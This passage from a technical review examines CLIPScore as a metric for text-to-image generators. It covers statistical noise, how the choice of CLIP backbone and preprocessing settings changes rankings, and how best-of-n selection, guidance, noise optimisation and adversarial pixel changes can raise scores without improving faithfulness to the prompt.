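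The CLIPScore figures are also hard to interpret. One appendix gives final scores of about 1.9 to 2.1, while another describes a rise from 3.0 to 3.2. The original formula cannot exceed 2.5, and a score of 1.9 would require a cosine similarity of 0.76. The size of the change is therefore uninformative, though its direction may still be useful.

### When a narrow band is a problem

CLIPScore can distinguish two generators when the difference between their scores is large relative to the noise, even though Kasaei and colleagues observed that its values bunch together in the middle of its range. If all generators scored between 30.0 and 30.5 and repeated measurements varied by only 0.01, the metric could separate dozens of them.

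For one image, the noise is large. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), CLIPScores computed as 100 times the cosine had standard deviations of 3.5 to 3.7 points, which gave an average over 200 images a standard error of about 0.26. However, much of the variation comes from the prompts, and two generators tested on the same prompts share it. A paired t-test removes the shared part by analysing the difference in score for each prompt. With d̄ for the average difference, s for the standard deviation of each generator's scores, r for the correlation between the two generators' scores and n for the number of prompts,

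$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{2(1-r)/n}}$$

With a gap of 0.15 points, 1,000 prompts and s = 3.6, t would be 0.9 if the scores were uncorrelated, which could easily be due to chance. At a correlation of 0.8, t would be 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Whether the gap is statistically significant therefore depends on the correlation, which papers seldom report. *JoLT* uses a paired Wilcoxon test, which relies on the ranks of the differences, and corrects for the number of comparisons, although it lists CLIPScore only as a legacy metric.

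In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) ran paired t-tests on images for 1,000 COCO captions. They generated the images with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a diffusion model's starting noise.

| Generator | CLIPScore for each seed | VQAScore for each seed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.39, 26.34, 26.36 | 91.2, 90.9, 91.1 |
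| Stable Diffusion XL | 25.93, 25.81, 25.85 | 86.6, 86.0, 85.8 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 25.78, 25.71, 25.75 | 87.0, 87.2, 86.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25.76, 25.58, 25.76 | 76.3, 75.8, 77.3 |

All the CLIPScores lie within one point of each other, but the metric still distinguished the models. Stable Diffusion 3 ranked first and Stable Diffusion XL second with every seed, and Stable Diffusion XL's lead of 0.15 over PixArt-Sigma was statistically significant.

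PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5 swapped ranks under one of the three seeds, which Zhang and Wan count against CLIPScore. They argue that small margins can't fully explain the swap, because under another seed the gap between these two generators (0.13) was larger than the gap between PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion XL (0.10), a pair whose order never changed. But averaged over the three seeds, the first gap is 0.05 and the second is 0.12, so chance is enough to explain the swap.

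The near tie is more worrying, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the oldest of the four and VQAScore put it about 10 points below PixArt-Sigma. Zhang and Wan collected no human ratings, so their data don't show which metric is right, although VQAScore agreed better with people in the earlier comparisons.

In another of their tests, adding 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255 made no visible difference to an image but changed its CLIPScore by an average of 0.74 points, more than the 0.63 points between the best and worst generators with the first seed. If these changes go up and down at random, they add only about 0.03 points of noise to an average over 1,000 images. They matter much more when someone uses CLIPScore to choose between two images.

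A significant difference in scores may also be too small for anyone to notice, and it may favour the wrong generator. To tell whether CLIPScore is saturated, researchers need paired tests of the scores and the human ratings on the same images. If people reliably see a difference but the scores don't differ significantly, the metric may lack sensitivity, provided the sample is large enough. In the example above, 1,000 prompts would be enough to detect a gap of 0.2 points about 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.8. If both differences are significant but point in opposite directions, the metric is biased, as it probably is when comparing Stable Diffusion images with COCO photographs.

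### Later generators

*IMAGINE-E* (2025) compared six generators, including FLUX.1, Midjourney and DALL-E 3, using CLIPScore and human evaluation. On prompts for photographic images, CLIPScores ranged from 28.5 to 30.7 and human scores from 5.9 to 9.4. FLUX.1 had the lowest CLIPScore and the highest human score.

The paper nevertheless describes CLIPScore as relatively consistent with the human scores on these prompts. The rank correlation is −0.03 across all six generators but 0.70 without FLUX.1, so the conclusion depends on whether FLUX.1 is included. The human scores may reflect image quality as well as faithfulness, and the paper gives no standard errors for the averages.

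There is little systematic evidence about the successors to these systems. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that CLIPScore still gives high scores to generated images in which two subjects have swapped colours, but it offers this as an illustration, not a measured rate. If strong generators mostly get the objects right and their remaining mistakes are in colours, counts and positions, CLIPScore will be worst at telling them apart in the areas where they still differ.

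## The same images rescored with different CLIP models

Using a different CLIP model can change the scale of CLIPScore without changing the order of the generators, so scores from different models aren't comparable. It can also change the order, in which case a paper's conclusion depends on which CLIP model it used.

### Scale and order

Suppose three CLIP models, P, Q and R, score the same images from generators A, B and C. The table gives invented average scores, expressed as cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

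| Generator | Backbone P | Backbone Q | Backbone R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| B | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.6 |
| C | 28.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Q's averages are much lower than P's, but the ranking is the same. The gap matters only when someone compares scores across backbones. If one paper reports 28.0 for C using P and another reports 22.0 for A using Q, C looks six points better than A, although C ranks last under both backbones.

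R puts B ahead of A. If u is the change in a generator's average when R replaces P, then

$$\text{gap}_R = \text{gap}_P + (u_A - u_B)$$

A's score falls by 9.0 and B's by 7.4, a difference of 1.6, so A goes from 1.0 ahead to 0.6 behind. An equal fall would have left the gap unchanged. The order changes only when the new backbone raises the trailing generator's score relative to the leader's by more than the original gap. This could happen if B's pictures often contained words from the prompt and R responded more strongly to writing, as the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/32 did in the single-word test.

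The average scores of two text-to-image models can also change order even when the ranking of individual images stays the same. Suppose one backbone scores model A's two images 34 and 26 and both of model B's 29.5, so A leads by 30 to 29.5. A second backbone that compresses high scores might give A's images 25 and 20 and each of B's 23. The images are ranked as before, but B now leads by 23 to 22.5. Rank correlations between backbones, computed over images, wouldn't show this reversal.

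### What differs between backbones

ViT-B/32 is a "base"-size Vision Transformer that splits an image into patches 32 pixels wide. L, H and bigG are progressively larger models. An encoder gets more patches from an image if the patches are smaller or the image is larger. At 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-B/32 has 49 patches, ViT-B/16 has 196 and ViT-L/14 has 256. ViT-L/14@336, which takes a 336 × 336 image, has 576. A small object that shares a patch with its surroundings in ViT-B/32 may fill several patches in ViT-L/14@336.

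Two CLIP models with the same architecture can differ in their training data. OpenAI used its own image-text pairs, while many public models use LAION-2B or DataComp, a later collection filtered from CommonPool. LAION's makers discarded pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored poorly, so scores from a LAION model and an OpenAI model are not fully independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

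The learned logit scale α can also differ between models. In the training loss, a cosine difference of 0.05 at α = 100 has the same effect as a difference of 0.10 at α = 50, so a backbone with a smaller α may have more widely spread cosines.

Variants such as Long-CLIP accept more than the 77 tokens that OpenAI's models allow. If a prompt has 150 tokens, the two kinds of model score the image against different texts.

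### Settings that papers often leave out

Even with the same CLIP model, the score depends on how the image and text are preprocessed. Some evaluations drop the original "A photo depicts" prefix, which doesn't suit a prompt that asks for a watercolour.

OpenAI's standard preprocessing can remove part of the picture, because it shrinks the shorter side to the model's input size and then crops a square from the centre. For an image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, that keeps only the middle 56% of the width. If the prompt asks for a lighthouse and the generator puts it near the left edge, the encoder never receives it. Squeezing the whole image into a square keeps the lighthouse but distorts the picture, and padding the image with blank bars makes everything in it smaller. Two papers can handle this differently and both correctly report "CLIPScore, ViT-L/14".

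### Fixed 3D scenes under hundreds of settings

The most extensive test of such settings used systems that build 3D rooms from text. To compute a CLIPScore for a room, researchers must first render a picture of it, which adds choices about the camera and lighting. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners*, Lam, Li and Lyu (2026) built one room for each of 50 prompts with each of six generators, then kept those 300 rooms unchanged while scoring them with 19 metrics. Fourteen of the metrics were CLIP or close relatives such as SigLIP, and the others included VQAScore and GPT-4o acting as a judge.

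For each metric, they changed one setting at a time: the image resolution, focal length, lighting, background, two camera angles and the wording around the prompt. The default wording was "a top-down view of" followed by the prompt, with 336 alternatives. They also tested paraphrases of the prompts but left them out of the rankings because each prompt had its own set.

Their first measure compares the effect of a setting with the differences between generators:

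$$\rho = \frac{\text{average variance of one room's score across settings}}{\text{variance of the six generators' average scores}}$$

This ρ is unrelated to Spearman's. A value above 1 means that changing the setting moves a room's score more than the generators' averages differ. Each of the 19 metrics had a ρ above 1 for at least one setting. With ViT-B/32, ρ was 6.8 for the wording and 13.9 for the camera's pitch (its vertical angle).

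A large ρ may reflect only a change of scale, because a shift that affects all six generators equally doesn't change how they compare. The second measure, Kendall's W, therefore compares the order of the generators across settings. It is 1 when the order is always the same and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common. The table summarises the results for the 14 CLIP-type models.

| What changed | Kendall's W, lowest to highest | Models whose top generator changed |
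|---|---|---|
| Wording around the prompt | 0.79 to 0.97 | 8 of 14 |
| Image resolution | 0.84 to 1.00 | 4 of 14 |
| Camera pitch | 0.34 to 0.84 | 14 of 14 |

Wording mostly changed the scale of the scores. Excluding the two SigLIP models, the gap between a typical room's highest and lowest scores across the wordings was 26% to 57% of its average score, but the order of the generators stayed much the same. With ViT-B/32, the same generator ranked first under all 337 wordings. Camera pitch changed the order far more, but this effect is probably exaggerated because one generator, Reason-3D, used an inverted angle convention, so its rooms were seen from a different angle than the others at the same pitch setting.

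Across all the settings except paraphrasing, the winner changed at least once for 18 of the 19 metrics, all but GPT-4o. When Lam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 new prompts, it changed at least once for all 19. But each metric was tested under hundreds of settings, and on average the winner changed in only about 60 of them in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The top scores were also often very close. With ViT-L/14, the top two generators were just 0.07 points apart at the default settings, with a 95% interval of about one point either way.

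None of the reversals survived a correction for the number of comparisons searched. For nine of the 19 metrics, the team found two generators whose order changed between settings, with a 95% interval excluding zero in each direction. But they had searched 110,295 comparisons (19 metrics × 15 pairs of generators × 387 settings), and a search that large will find some such cases by chance. Fifty prompts may be too few. In simulations of a follow-up limited to four selected reversals, another sample of 50 prompts had only a 35% to 57% chance of confirming each one.

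The study's default results are more relevant to replacing one backbone with another than its winner counts, which only measure the effect of changing settings within each metric. By default, 16 of the 19 metrics ranked Scenethesis first, and 17 did so on the new prompts. Swapping the metric at fixed settings therefore usually didn't change the winner, at least when one generator was fairly strong. The order of closely matched generators is less stable. With a LAION-trained ViT-L/14, I-Design led LayoutVLM by 0.25 points, but dropping the "A" from "A top-down view of" put LayoutVLM ahead by 0.06.

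The camera results mostly don't apply to ordinary generated images, because the generator sets the viewpoint and lighting and nobody changes them at scoring time. Wording still affects the scores of ordinary generated images, though perhaps by a different amount, because many of the tested phrases asserted a viewpoint that may have been wrong for some renders. Calling the tested pictures "renderings" gave the highest scores on all 19 metrics, and calling them "photos" gave the lowest on average. The effect is partly legitimate because the pictures were renderings, but it suggests that "A photo depicts" would lower the scores of paintings and drawings.

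### Whether a larger backbone agrees better with people

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) compared nine OpenAI backbones with human ratings of AI-Pastiche, a set of 953 imitation paintings that 12 generators made from 73 prompts. People saw several images for one prompt together and rated each as good, neutral or bad at following it. The correlation between these ratings and CLIP's cosines, after rescaling, ranged from 0.38 to 0.44. Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.7 on average.

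ViT-L/14@336 had the highest correlation, at 0.437, but the other models didn't rank by size. ViT-B/32, the smallest Vision Transformer, scored 0.411, higher than ViT-B/16 at 0.383. If people rated all 953 images, each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.03, so the ranking of the middle models means little. The gap between the models and human agreement is much larger than the gap between any two models.

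Part of that gap arises because people were told to consider style and visible defects as well as content. Asperti and colleagues found that CLIP's image vectors contained almost no usable information about the defects. Adding a human defect score to the cosine raised the correlations by 0.06 to 0.08, about as much as the difference between the best and worst backbones. CLIP also made errors about content. For a prompt describing two knights fighting on horseback, it scored the picture well although only one knight appeared. The team also had to shorten the prompts to fit the 77-token limit, so the cosines and the ratings were not always based on the same details.

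In an earlier comparison using 3D chairs and tables, Amaduzzi, Lisanti and colleagues (*Looking at words and points with attention*, 2023) showed people a description and two shapes, and kept 2,153 cases in which everyone chose the same shape. The table shows how often CLIP's cosine similarity to the description was higher for that shape, using the best-matching view when there were several.

| Rendered views | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
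|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| 20 | 75.9% | 77.1% |

Using 20 views instead of one added five to seven points, while the larger backbone added at most about one. Rendering the shapes as point clouds instead of solid surfaces lowered the best version's result by six points. Amaduzzi and colleagues reported only the two strongest backbones they tried, so the full range may be wider.

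In the 3D-room study, 20 people compared intact rooms with copies in which all the furniture had been moved and turned at random. When they expressed a preference, they chose the intact room 82% of the time. ViT-L/14@336 gave the intact room the higher score in 16 of 25 pairs and agreed with the human majority in 13. The result is imprecise with so few pairs, but this large OpenAI model clearly didn't judge spatial arrangement reliably.

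*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, by Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026), offers more indirect evidence. They asked Qwen3.5, a large model that processes images and text, how similar pairs of dog photographs were, and compared its answers with the similarities between CLIP's image vectors. Because the test compares images with each other and uses a model as the judge, it can't show how well a backbone measures faithfulness. It does show that a backbone that recognises objects better doesn't necessarily produce similarities closer to another judge's.

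The next table compares results for the four OpenAI Vision Transformers. The first two columns of results come from Asperti and colleagues. The first gives how often CLIP picked a museum painting's own summary out of 1,521, and the second gives the correlation with human ratings of AI-Pastiche. The third, from Lam and colleagues, gives the share of cases in which an intact room outscored a damaged one, averaged over four kinds of damage. The last gives the correlation with Qwen3.5.

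| Backbone | Paintings matched | Human ratings | Intact room preferred | Qwen3.5 on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 68% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71% | 0.38 | 70% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L/14 | 79% | 0.43 | 74% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L/14@336 | 81% | 0.44 | 76% | 0.26 |

Larger models are clearly better at finding the right text among many. They are also somewhat better at detecting damaged rooms, mostly when furniture is missing or badly chosen. When only the layout was scrambled, the four models scored between 56% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Agreement with human ratings hardly improves with size.

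Training seems to matter at least as much as size. The 3D-room study included seven ViT-L/14 models trained on different data or by different methods. Their averages for damaged rooms ranged from 68% to 79%, a wider range than between OpenAI's smallest and largest Vision Transformers. Ghiasvand and colleagues raised the correlation for ViT-B/16 from 0.28 to 0.79 by fine-tuning it on Qwen3.5's judgments of dogs. A bigger backbone is a reasonable default, but claiming that it measures faithfulness better requires human ratings of the kind of images being compared.

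### Choosing a backbone after seeing the results

Researchers may have good reasons to replace the usual backbone. In *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained faster versions of two image generators, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and scored their images with Jina CLIP v2 instead of OpenAI's base and large models, citing its "improved image-text alignment". A newer model may well be better, but examples in which OpenAI's models rank two images in the wrong order would be weak evidence for it, because every backbone gets many pairs wrong. A convincing case would need human-rated images that the researchers had not picked for the purpose.

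The choice of CLIP model matters here because some of the margins are tiny. With three generation steps, Cai and colleagues' version of Flux scored 33.10 and its closest rival, Flux-Schnell, scored 33.06. With four steps, the scores were 33.20 and 33.17. Averaging over 30,000 prompts can make gaps this small statistically reliable for one CLIP model, but a different model could easily reverse them. The main results table gives only the Jina scores. Nothing suggests that the team chose Jina because it favoured their method. Their leads over other rivals were larger, in some cases more than a point.

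Still, picking a scorer after seeing the scores is a way to game CLIPScore that requires no change to the generator. Suppose two generators are equally good and each backbone is equally likely to favour either one. If the backbones disagree independently, the chance that at least one of k backbones favours a researcher's own generator is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If two equally good systems are scored with three independent CLIP backbones, the chance that at least one backbone favors a given system is 87.5%. Real backbones tend to agree, so the true chance is lower, but it is still above the 50% for a single backbone chosen in advance. Trying several prefixes or resizing methods has the same effect. In the 3D-room study, the best wording for each metric beat the default by a median of 17%, so anyone who used the best wording only for their own system would gain an unfair advantage.

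Whether choosing the best-performing backbone is self-serving depends on whose result it helps. Amaduzzi and colleagues chose the best-performing one for CLIP, the competitor to their own metric, which made their metric's advantage look smaller.

One safeguard is to choose the CLIP model before scoring. For a follow-up experiment, Lam and colleagues wrote down a rule for selecting one of the 14 CLIP-type models. They followed it and used SigLIP instead of the more familiar OpenAI ViT-L/14. Researchers who have already tried several CLIP models can report the scores from all of them. A lead that holds across CLIP models with different training data is more credible than one that appears with a single model.

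### What a paper needs to report

"CLIPScore with ViT-L/14" doesn't identify a measurement. At least seven different models in the 3D-room study fit that architecture, and a fine-tuned copy would fit it too. To let others reproduce the score, a paper needs to give:

- the exact model file and version, including its training data
- the full text given to the encoder, with any prefix, and what happened to prompts that were too long
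- the image resolution, and whether preprocessing cropped, squeezed or padded the image
- the formula, including any scaling factor and cut-off
- the prompts, the number of images per prompt, and a margin of error for differences between generators
- every backbone and setting the authors tried, and when they chose the one they report

Published papers often fall short of this. Lam and colleagues drew up a 43-item checklist for 3D evaluations and applied it to two papers. The Holodeck paper fully disclosed 15 items and the HSM paper 11. Some items, such as lighting, apply only to rendered scenes, but the HSM paper also omitted the wording of its captions and the exact versions of three scoring models. Neither paper reported a margin of error or released the images it scored.

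Releasing the images would help most. Others could then rescore them with CLIP models released after the paper, or have people judge them, without rebuilding the generator.

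## Images optimised to raise a CLIP score

A CLIP score may be fairly accurate for ordinary generated images but fail on images chosen or altered to raise it. A user can raise the score without changing the generator's weights by generating several images and keeping the one that scores highest, using CLIP to guide the generator while it makes an image, or adjusting the pixels or the starting noise until the score goes up. The further a method can move from what the generator would normally produce, the more it can raise the score without making the image more faithful to the prompt.

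### Choosing the best of n images

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling as the simplest way to use a reward without changing the generator. The generator makes n images for one prompt, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

Every candidate is an ordinary output of the generator, which limits how often the choice can go wrong. If a share p of all outputs fool the scorer, the chance that at least one of n images does is at most np, so the chance of choosing such an image is no higher. If p is one in a million, the highest-scoring of 256 images will be one that fools the scorer for at most about one prompt in 3,900.

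The gain from choosing the highest-scoring image is also limited. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 is only 2.8 above it. If faithfulness is also normally distributed and has a correlation of r with the score, its expected gain is r times as large. With r = 0.3, faithfulness improves by about 0.5 standard deviations when choosing from 10 images and by about 0.85 when choosing from 256. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) points out that an imperfect scorer's top choice may not be the image people would prefer.

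Human comparisons suggest that selecting images by CLIP score improves how well they match the caption. Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with the original DALL-E, with and without using CLIP scores to select DALL-E's images. Counting ties as half a win, people thought GLIDE matched the caption better 83% of the time without selection and 71% with it. GLIDE's win rate for photorealism barely changed, from 91% to 89%. At a second DALL-E setting, GLIDE's win rate fell from 80% to 69% for caption match and rose from 84% to 87% for photorealism. Each figure is based on 1,000 comparisons, so the changes in photorealism could be noise, but the changes in caption match are too large to be.

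### GLIDE's guidance experiment

GLIDE is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. CLIP guidance changes each step slightly, in the direction that raises CLIP's match between the image and the caption fastest (the gradient). If μ is the model's predicted mean for the next, less noisy image, the guided version is

$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x}\big(f(x)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

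where x is the current noisy image, c is the caption, f and g are CLIP's encoders, Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength. Nichol and colleagues trained a special CLIP model on noisy images for this purpose, because the public models had learned only from clean ones.

Classifier-free guidance does not use CLIP's gradient. GLIDE predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption (∅), then exaggerates the difference:

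$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x,\varnothing)\big)$$

To make this possible, the team had fine-tuned GLIDE with 20% of the captions left blank.

The automatic comparison used CLIP score and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). FID compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for a set of generated images and a set of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike, but FID does not measure whether the images match their prompts. Strengthening either CLIP guidance or classifier-free guidance raised the CLIP score and worsened the FID. At equal FID, CLIP guidance reached a much higher CLIP score, but classifier-free guidance was as good or better on nearly all the comparisons that did not involve CLIP.

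Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that score highly by exploiting a weakness in the scoring model. The guiding model was a ViT-L and the scoring model was the public ViT-B/16, so the two must have at least partly shared any such weakness. This is plausible because half of the guiding model's main training data came from the dataset used to train the public model.

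To test their suspicion, they showed people pairs of images and asked which matched the caption better or looked more photorealistic. They turned the votes into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If methods A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that people choose A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

| Method | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
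| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

By this formula, people would choose classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance 62% of the time for caption match and 71% of the time for photorealism. So although CLIP guidance had the advantage in CLIP score, it was worse at matching images to captions, which is what the score is meant to measure.

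CLIP guidance still matched captions far better than no guidance, with a predicted win rate of 69%, but the improvement was much smaller than the CLIP scores indicated. It achieved about 62% of the improvement in caption rating that classifier-free guidance did. For photorealism, its predicted win rate over no guidance was only 52%.

The human test compared each method at the strength people liked best, not at equal FID. This was fair to CLIP guidance, but it doesn't show how people would have judged the images with the highest CLIP scores. The votes also don't prove that the images were adversarial examples. CLIP guidance might have strengthened some visible property that raises the CLIP score but that people don't care about.

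### Optimising the starting noise or the whole path

A diffusion model can turn the same starting noise into the same image every time, so one can backpropagate the CLIP score's gradient through the model and adjust the noise to raise the score. The diffusion model still generates the final image, but the adjusted noise may be unlike any it would normally receive.

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents DTO, a method that adjusts the starting noise and also freely changes the model's prediction at every step. Changing the predictions can carry the image far from anything the model would produce, so DTO pulls them back towards the model's own after each update.

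The table compares DTO with choosing the best of 10 images and with DNO, an earlier method that optimises the noise. All three used HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, as the reward. The scores are averages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 400 prompts, with unoptimised Stable Diffusion 3 included for comparison.

| Images | HPSv2 (the reward) | CLIPScore | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
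| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unoptimised | 23.5 | 29.0 | 70.4 |
| Best of 10 | 27.5 | 30.2 | 76.9 |
| Noise optimisation (DNO) | 33.7 | 30.2 | 76.7 |
| DTO | 40.8 | 30.5 | 79.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unoptimised | 29.7 | 29.5 | 83.9 |

DTO raised the reward more than four times as much as best-of-10 did, but raised VQAScore only about a third more. DNO also raised the reward much more than best-of-10 did, but with no gain in VQAScore.

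Some of the extra reward could reflect better-looking images, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. HPSv2 scored the DTO images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 well above those from the much newer Stable Diffusion 3. VQAScore and ImageReward scored them lower, even though ImageReward, like HPSv2, is a model of human preference.

The optimisation had some benefit, since DTO had the highest VQAScore of the methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues report that human evaluation also favoured it. But a higher reward can come with a worse match to the prompt. ReNeg, which optimises the negative prompt (a description of what to avoid), raised HPSv2 from 23.5 to 29.1 while VQAScore fell from 70.4 to 66.7.

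### One image for many captions

Optimising pixels directly removes the generator, so nothing keeps the result looking like a picture. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to find images that each score high for many unrelated captions.

One image was optimised to match the titles and artists of ten famous works, including the "Mona Lisa", "Guernica" and "The Starry Night". The real works had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. People can recognise nothing in the optimised image, yet it had a cosine of 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. A second version looked like an ordinary picture with some odd surface patterns and still reached 0.45 to 0.49.

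Such high scores are possible partly because CLIP gives even a true pair a low cosine. Suppose the text vectors of n captions all have a cosine of k with one another. A vector that points equally towards all of them has a cosine with each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)k}{n}}$$

If ten captions have nothing in common (k = 0), the score is 0.32, about as high as a real painting scores with its title. If k is 0.23, the score rises to 0.55. Ordinary pictures don't seem to produce image vectors like this, because CLIP places image and text vectors in separate regions, but optimisation can find pixels that do.

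The effect extends to captions that the search did not target. An image optimised for 25 ImageNet class names outscored 99.9% of the real photographs from those classes. It also outscored 87% of the photographs from the other 975 classes on those classes' own names. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that the effect extends to names related in meaning to the targets. They tested this by optimising a separate image for half of the terms under each of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". With few exceptions, each image scored almost as high on the other half.

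Related meanings may explain only part of the result. Twenty-five randomly chosen classes are unlikely to have close relatives among most of the other 975, so the image's vector may also have moved towards the region that text vectors share. The test shows that an image can have a very high CLIPScore, even for several prompts, without containing anything recognisable.

### The sunglasses that never appeared

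An optimised image can also look normal but lack the requested content. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-editing method that trains a small network for each picture to raise a chosen reward while keeping the result close to the original. In one example, the request was to add sunglasses and the reward was the cosine similarity from CLIP ViT-L/14. Optimisation raised the similarity from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared.

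Zhou and colleagues then replaced the CLIP reward with a signal from the generator, Stable Diffusion 3. The signal compares the generator's predictions for a description of the original picture and a description of the edited one. This version added clearly visible sunglasses, and its cosine was 0.271. CLIPScore would rank it below the earlier result, which did not show the requested edit.

The sunglasses example is a single case, chosen to show the value of the replacement signal. On 300 face edits, raising the CLIP cosine worked better than that example might suggest. FASTER's average cosine was 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the next best of seven methods, and it had the best ImageReward but came sixth on HPSv2. The picture without sunglasses also scored almost exactly 0.354, so the score alone can't show how many faces received the requested change.

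The strength of the optimisation also matters. In a test that used ImageReward as the reward, the strongest setting raised the ImageReward score little more than moderate settings did, while HPSv2, CLIPScore and an aesthetic score all got worse as the optimisation continued. Zhou and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the test covered only three pictures.

### Why the gradient finds such images

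CLIP's score is differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel value would affect it. Suppose an optimiser may change each pixel value by at most ε. If g_i is the effect of value i on the score s, then for small changes δ_i

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The largest possible increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the g_i. An optimiser achieves it by raising every value with a positive effect and lowering every value with a negative one.

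A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by the full brightness range would move the cosine by 0.0001. If every value instead changes by ε = 2/255 of that range, in whichever direction raises the cosine, the cosine can rise by about 0.12. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 0.0003. A scorer can therefore seem stable under random noise yet be very sensitive to changes that follow its gradient.

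In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) raised the average CLIP ViT-B/32 cosine of pure noise images from 0.203 to 0.304 with changes limited to 2/255. The altered noise scored slightly higher than successful edits by Imagic, a text-based editing system, which averaged 0.303 without any such changes.

CLIP is trained on web images, so its contrastive loss never penalises a high score for a pattern that doesn't occur in them. A search that follows the gradient of the score can end up at such patterns. Best-of-n sampling doesn't use the gradient and can only choose among images the generator has already made.

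### Making the scorer robust

If the weakness comes from training, different training might remove it. Adversarial training generates small changes that lower the score of a matching image-caption pair, then adjusts the model to keep the score high despite them. *CLIPAG* (2023) applied this to CLIP and found that following the score's gradient then changed an image in ways that people could see fit the text.

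Ganz and Elad's model, CLIP-JEM, adds a second kind of training. The model generates images by following its own gradient from random noise, then learns to score these images lower than real photographs.

The table shows average cosines for successful edits by Imagic, the unedited originals and pure noise, scored against the text of the requested edit. "Altered" means that Ganz and Elad changed each pixel value by up to 2/255 to lower the scores of the successful edits and raise those of the originals and the noise.

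| Images | CLIP | CLIP, altered | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

The alterations moved the successful edits from first place to last in CLIP's ranking, below pure noise. CLIP-JEM's ranking stayed the same, but their lead over the unedited images shrank from 0.021 to 0.009. A larger permitted change might well have put the unedited images ahead.

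CLIP-JEM is also more sensitive than CLIP to image quality. When Ganz and Elad blended Imagic's images with random noise, CLIP gave higher scores to the noisier versions until the blend was roughly half noise. CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased.

Optimising pixels against CLIP-JEM gives recognisable pictures. With a large image encoder, 50 steps from random noise towards each COCO caption produced images with an FID of 26.7. *CLIPAG*'s method with the same encoder had an FID of 82.0, or 47.6 when it averaged over several altered views of each image. The averaged version had a higher CLIP score than CLIP-JEM, 33.4 compared with 31.7, despite its worse FID.

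A smaller version of CLIP-JEM shows the same problem. Its images had a poor FID of 68.3 but a CLIP score of 34.5, the highest of any system in the comparison. This version started as a ViT-B/32, the same model used to compute the score, which probably raised its result. A robust CLIP can therefore guide a search towards better images while an ordinary CLIP still ranks the results wrongly.

Later work supports the case for robust training, though on a different task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often CLIP's image encoder correctly predicts which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B was right 85% of the time on unaltered pictures, but 0% after changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. After adversarial training, it was right 91% of the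 time on unaltered pictures and 72% of the time on altered ones. The gain on unaltered pictures is notable because robust training usually reduces accuracy.

Croce and colleagues also started from a plain grey image and optimised it to match the image vector of a photograph. Optimising with ordinary CLIP produced only noise, while using the robust version produced a picture with the right content. These tests compare images with images, so they don't show that a robust CLIP is better at judging whether an image fits a prompt.

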